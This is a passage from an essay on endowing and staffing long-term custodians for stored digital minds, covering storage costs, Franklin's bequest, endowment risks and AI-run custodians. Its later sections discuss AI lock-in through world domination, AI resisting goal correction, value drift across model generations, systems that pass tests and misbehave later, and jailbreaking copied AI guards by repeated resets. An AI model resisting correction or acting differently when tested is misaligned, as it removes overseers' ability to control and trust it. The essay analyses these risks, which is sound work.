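Assuming no return at all has two problems, although it looks very prudent. Even if costs doubled in the first few years, the money would still pay for about a century of storage.

The first is the yearly cost in the calculation. Permaweb Journal puts the price of storing a terabyte at about $16,000, with copies on 20 or more machines. Spread over 20 copies and 200 years, that is $4 a year for each copy, about a twentieth of Backblaze's price. It is less than the cost of the disk alone, which was about €5 per terabyte a year in January 2026. Miners also earn newly issued tokens, but the network issues fewer of them over time.

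The reserve is also held in the network's token, while miners pay for disks and electricity in ordinary money. According to an account of the fund on Coinlive, the token's price is one of the main influences on the fund's health. The token traded at around $90 at its peak in November 2021 and at around $6 by the end of 2022. Tokens that would have paid for 200 years of storage at the peak would have paid for about 13 years at the later price. People who deposited data when the token was cheap have done much better, but the reserve's value still rises and falls with the network's popularity. If users lost faith in Arweave, the token's price would fall and miners would want to leave at the same time.

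Either service might be a reasonable place for one extra replica of a small file, such as a model's weights, if the client encrypts it first. I wouldn't treat either replica as certain to last 200 years.

### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each, then worth about $4,400, for loan funds meant to run for 200 years. Each city was to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan every year. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the same exchange rate. Each city would share that money with its state government.

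| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4,400 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| After about 100 years | $580,000 | $390,000 | $90,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | about $5 million | over $2 million |

Both funds lasted the full 200 years, through a civil war, several banking crises and the Great Depression. They are among the more encouraging precedents for a client who wants a backup kept for centuries, but nobody has a list of the similar bequests that failed.

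The cities didn't follow the plan for long. Factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships, and some borrowers didn't repay. Boston moved most of its money into an investment fund run by a life insurance company. Philadelphia kept lending for longer, and later lent to home buyers. Boston spent its first payout on a technical school, and much of the final money also went to education. Franklin's aim was broad enough to allow these changes, and he would probably have approved of most of them, but the custodian of a mind can't switch to a similar purpose.

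Boston and Philadelphia started with the same sum and the same instructions. Boston earned about 4.5% a year in the first century and Philadelphia about 3%, and that small difference left Boston with more than four times as much.

Prices also rose about fifteenfold over the two centuries. Boston's $5 million was 28% of the forecast in dollars, but about 2% after adjusting for inflation.

### Other ways to lose the money

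Inflation does the most damage to funds that hold cash or ordinary bonds. If inflation cancels the whole return, an endowment of 34 times the yearly cost lasts 34 years. In 1923, hyperinflation in Germany made bonds and savings in marks practically worthless, and many charitable foundations lost everything. But the Fuggerei's foundation owned forests, which kept their value.

An early investment loss can ruin a fund. If yearly costs stay flat, a fund that starts with 34 times the yearly cost, loses 40% in its first year and earns 3% a year from then on runs out about 30 years later. Fees can be just as costly. A 1% yearly management fee cuts a 3% return to 2%, which raises the endowment needed from 34 to 51 times the yearly cost.

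A government can also take the money, as Parliament took the chantries' endowments. The fund is a more tempting target than the backup because money is useful to anyone who seizes it. Splitting the fund among several countries limits what any one government can take, but each part then needs its own trustees and legal basis. English law, for example, generally doesn't allow a non-charitable trust to run for ever, and a trust for a stored mind that is not legally a person might not count as charitable.

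An endowment can be diverted from its purpose even when everyone acts in good faith. In 1928 an anonymous donor gave Britain about £500,000, to be invested until it could pay off the entire national debt. By 2022 the National Fund had grown to around £600 million, but the debt was more than £2 trillion. The High Court decided that the fund had no realistic chance of paying off the debt and let the government use the money to reduce it at once. The court used its cy-près power, which a later court could also apply to a mind's endowment.

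Large funds attract this kind of attention, so a bigger endowment is not safer in every respect. If a client pays in $37 million to cover a possible doubling of costs and costs don't double, the trustees will have far more money than storage requires. The trust deed should specify what the surplus is for, such as extra replicas, test restores or research into running old minds, before others propose different uses for it.

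## Whether custodians run by AI systems would last longer

Trustees retire, and their successors may want to use the money and the vault differently. A custodian staffed by AI systems might avoid this, because a copy started from the same file in 200 years would begin with the same aims as the first. No such custodian exists, so the case for one is theoretical.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the fullest argument that AI could help institutions last longer. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, the paper argues, people could build institutions that competently pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. "Lock-in" is the point after which some important feature of the future is largely settled. The paper argues only that such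 institutions are possible and says little about whether anyone would build them.

### The lock-in argument

The argument has three steps:

1. **Preserve the goal.** A written rule can't answer questions about cases its author never imagined, but a stored mind can. The institution saves an AI system that understands the goal in detail, adds error-correcting data and keeps copies in many places.
2. **Staff the institution with AI systems that share the goal.** They don't age or die. The institution can reset them to their original state, test them in simulated crises and let several copies vote on hard decisions.
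3. **Hold off everyone else.** An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could stop anyone from building a rival to it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps of their argument about storage and security to be solid. They are less sure about the staff, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might change. Holden Karnofsky had already used lock-in in a wider argument about the importance of this century, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021) he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

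Staff who never die may also do less to help a custodian institution last than one might expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, mentioned by Finnveden and colleagues, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

A custodian of backups needs much less than the full argument:

| What the argument assumes | What a custodian needs |
|---|---|
| The goal survives without errors | The same, but the goal is tiny beside a petabyte backup |
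| The staff keep to it for millions of years | They keep to it for 200 years |
| AI can do every human job | AI can audit, repair, pay bills and hire people for the rest |
| The institution dominates the world | Others leave the custodian alone |

However, to protect its values, a dominant institution could halt technological progress so that its staff never met a situation they weren't prepared for. A custodian without that dominance can't stop the world from changing, so its staff have to keep learning, which might change their values. The custodian also remains subject to laws, owners and markets, so the figure of millions of years doesn't apply to it.

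### Copies with the same fault

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. Its guidance computer had shut down because its program tried to convert a number that was too large. The backup computer ran the same program and had just shut down for the same reason.

Copies of the same AI could all make the same mistake. Suppose a custodian makes one decision a year that could destroy the backup, such as whether to obey a doubtful deletion order. Five copies of an AI vote on it, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes, and the chance of a fatal decision in 200 years is 0.2%. But if a tenth of each copy's mistakes are shared by every copy, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 votes, and the chance rises to 18%, even with fifty copies.

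An attacker can also look for shared faults on purpose. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the perfected attack on every other copy. A thief with a stolen copy of an AI guard can make a million private attempts to talk it into opening a vault, resetting the copy after each one, whereas a human guard would allow only a few attempts and would remember them.

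A custodian could reduce the risk of shared faults by using AI systems from different developers, although these may have learned from much the same text and still have some of the same faults. The systems may also understand the custodian's purpose differently, which would lose part of the advantage of using copies of one system.

### A fixed purpose in a changed world

The faulty Ariane program came from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, on which the number had never grown so large. That part of the program failed because it was used unchanged on a different rocket.

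A custodian's instructions could fail like this too. Suppose the staff must restore a mind once engineers can repair a certain defect in it. After 150 years a repair exists, but it erases a tenth of the mind's memories. By then a new law also forbids keeping a person paused without fresh consent, which the mind can't give while paused. Even staff who kept exactly the original purpose would have to decide how to apply it.

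Finnveden and colleagues describe a procedure for such cases. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original judge, gives each the facts in a different order and lets them compare conclusions. If they can't agree, a cautious institution picks an option that is not ideal but certainly not disastrous. This sensible procedure should catch a judge whose values have shifted at random. But a judge from 2026 needs a long briefing on the intervening 150 years, and whoever writes it has great influence over the verdict.

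Cautious staff would also presumably keep the file and wait whenever they were in doubt. This protects the backup, but if they always wait, they never restore the person, which in effect is the same as deleting that person.

The goals of an AI custodian might be too hard to correct, or too hard to keep stable. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a system that updates its view of the world may reinterpret its goals, yet by default it will resist anyone who tries to change them. A client could therefore have a custodian that misunderstands its instructions and resists correction. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) doubts that unchangeable components or AI guardians would keep a human-level system's goals stable. The paper presents this doubt as a "strong feeling", and nobody can yet test it on such a system. It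 recommends giving the system goals for managing changes to its own goals.

### The staff are software too

An AI-run custodian has to keep its own AI staff restorable as well as the minds in its care. Unlike a paused mind, the staff run every day, so somebody should notice quickly when they stop working. But if the staff and the backup depend on the same chips or the same code library, one failure could disable both. If all the staff stop at once, they can't restart themselves, so someone outside the organization needs printed instructions for restarting them and the authority to use those instructions.

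An ordinary custodian will probably also have to replace the AI systems that run it, because it has to defend itself against attackers who use the newest ones. An institution that ruled the world could keep its original systems indefinitely by banning better ones.

Each time an AI custodian is replaced, its successor may not keep the purpose of preserving the backup. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems won't help it trample on other countries, suggests that a system should help build a successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantee. The paper adds that steering AI behaviour is already difficult, and that making the intended behaviour persist over many generations would presumably be harder.

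If a new model takes over every five years, an AI custodian goes through about 40 generations in 200 years. If each generation has a 1% chance of dropping or distorting the custodian's purpose, the chance that at least one does is 33%. This is about the same as the risk for the human board described earlier, whose leaders changed every 25 years with a 5% risk each time. To stay within the 0.25% risk allowed in the worked target, each AI generation would need a 99.994% chance of keeping the purpose, even if nothing else could go wrong.

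Frequent resets would reduce drift within a generation, but they may wrong the staff. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, though they think it may be possible to design AI systems that resets don't harm. A custodian founded to protect digital minds can't easily ignore this problem, because if its staff are persons, wiping their memories every evening is the kind of loss it is meant to prevent.

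### Who could stop the custodian?

If nobody could shut down a custodian, no government could close it the way governments closed the Bavarian abbeys. But its clients couldn't stop it either. If it ran their backups as unpaid labour or refused ever to wake them, the clients would have no court or rival custodian to turn to.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines a similar problem between humans and a much more capable AI. In its model, institutions can protect the weaker party by ensuring that the stronger one would suffer losses in a conflict, but only while those losses remain large relative to what the stronger party can produce. After that, the enforcer must be either another AI that cares about the weaker party or a constraint inside the first AI. In either case the client, who as a paused mind is about as weak as a party can be, still has to trust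 an AI system.

In a more encouraging example computed in the paper, a small group that controls something the AI depends on stays safe until the AI is nearly independent, even though the AI doesn't share the group's values. A client could copy this arrangement by letting outsiders control the custodian's money, electricity or computing power, much as Alcor's trustees hold the money for its patients. But a hostile government could use the same controls to shut the custodian down.

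A dominant custodian could also come under the wrong control. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold either minority rights or tyrannical rule forever. A tyrant who held everyone's backups could punish the same person repeatedly, even after that person died. For a client, several weaker custodians under different governments seem much safer than one that nobody can challenge, even if that one would last longer.

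### A century at a hundred times human speed

All the lifespans in the earlier sections come from a world in which people think at human speed. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", that typically run a thousand times faster than humans. He expects this economy to double every few weeks and the era to last a year or two. He also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. But his point that faster minds would make the economy change faster applies to any fast-running mind.

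If the minds that run companies and governments think 100 times faster than humans, and institutions change proportionally faster, those institutions would change as much in a century as human-run ones do in 10,000 years. Over the 200-year target, the equivalent would be 20,000 years.

| Institution | Half-life at human speed | Half-life at speed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 10 years | 5 weeks |
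| National constitution | 19 years | 10 weeks |
| State, at the rate since 1945 | about 1,160 years | 12 years |

If events happened 100 times faster, a state's chance of lasting 200 years would fall from 89% to about six in a million. Bostrom and Shulman draw a similar conclusion for living people. If wars and expropriations sped up to match digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan.

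A 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book argues that even a small risk of conflict between humans and ems (brain emulations) in each em generation adds up. For ems running 1,000 times faster than humans, a 25-year generation passes in nine days, so a 0.1% risk per generation becomes about 4% a year.

Physical processes don't speed up, which helps in some ways. Disks fail and buildings burn at the same rate as before, and armies take just as long to arrive. The true acceleration might therefore be far less than a hundredfold. But data transfer doesn't speed up either, so network speed, a minor expense today, could decide whether the backup survives. Copying a petabyte over a one-gigabit line still takes 93 days, or about 25 years as the fast minds experience it. Five custodians with five-week half-lives would lose every replica after about eight months on average, even if someone started replacing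 each lost copy immediately. With a line ten times as fast, they would last about 70 years.

AI staff could run fast enough to keep up, but Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a guard running at 100 times human speed would cost about 100 times as much. He also expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. Staff at that speed would experience three centuries in three years, so the custodian would have to replace them about 67 times in 200 years.

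A stored mind would be in the same position as Hanson's slow retirees. They live very cheaply, but the instability of the fast society around them limits how long they can expect to last. A paused mind is the extreme case, since it doesn't notice time passing and can't respond to events.

### Proposals for storing AI systems

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society store early AI systems so that it can compensate them later. Their first choice is to keep the full state of every running copy at the moment it ends. If that costs too much, they would keep enough to reconstruct the state exactly: the trained model, its training data, the random seeds and every input, including users' keystrokes. Failing that, they would keep as much as possible, so that someone could later make a close replica.

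The reconstruction option saves space but makes the custodian's job harder. An engineer would have to replay the system's whole history on software that rounds every number the way the original did, or the result might be a slightly different mind.

They suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI system's budget on this storage may be reasonable. At Backblaze's current price, storing seven replicas of a two-terabyte file of weights costs about $1,170 a year. An endowment of about $40,000 would pay for this permanently, even if storage never becomes cheaper, provided the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. So 0.1% would cover the weights of any system with a budget above $40 million. Saving the state of every copy could cost far more.

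Hanson suggests that ems might let others keep archived copies of them and wake one later to offer it a new role. A copy that refused might retire or end, as agreed beforehand. Someone storing a mind could allow such offers but require that a copy that refuses be returned to storage.

*Eigenism* (2026), an ethical theory for humans and AI systems, holds that a rational future would restore dormant minds in proportion to the evidence that their return would preserve and increase "connected wellbeing". Minds that expect to need restoring would then have a reason to keep others recoverable. This is a point in favour of AI staff, who could store their own backups in the same vault and so, like Alcor's trustees, have a personal stake in it. But the theory makes restoration depend on a later judgement of whether the mind would be good for others, so a client who wants a right to be restored should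 get it in a contract.

### What tests of AI systems can show

ChatGPT, which introduced most people to general-purpose AI systems, is not yet four years old. If an AI-run custodian had opened on the same day and lost nothing since, we could say with 95% confidence only that its yearly chance of ending was below about 54%.

Testing an AI judge can provide evidence much faster than waiting to see how it performs. For a decision that comes up once a year, the worked target allows an error rate of about 0.00125%, and showing that the judge meets it takes about 240,000 test decisions without a mistake. No human board could sit through that many, but testers could give them to fresh copies of the judge, many at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to the system. This is an advantage over human trustees, whom a client can assess only by their past conduct and their promises.

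However, the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a fault that every copy shares may appear only in other situations. Finnveden and colleagues also note that testers can't easily simulate inputs that build up over a long time, such as fifty years of experience in the job. A system that could recognise such inputs might behave well in every test and badly later. And a perfect score for this year's model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that fixing a system's behaviour for future generations would probably mean suppressing people's ability to modify its goals, an ability many regard as necessary for preventing accidents.

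For now, a client could give AI systems tasks where people can notice and undo mistakes. The systems could compare replicas, contact every key holder each week and look for a new custodian as soon as one fails. The earlier calculation showed that replacing failed custodians sooner makes it far less likely that every replica is lost. An AI system doing this work wouldn't have to keep its purpose for two centuries, because the custodians could replace it whenever it stopped doing the job.
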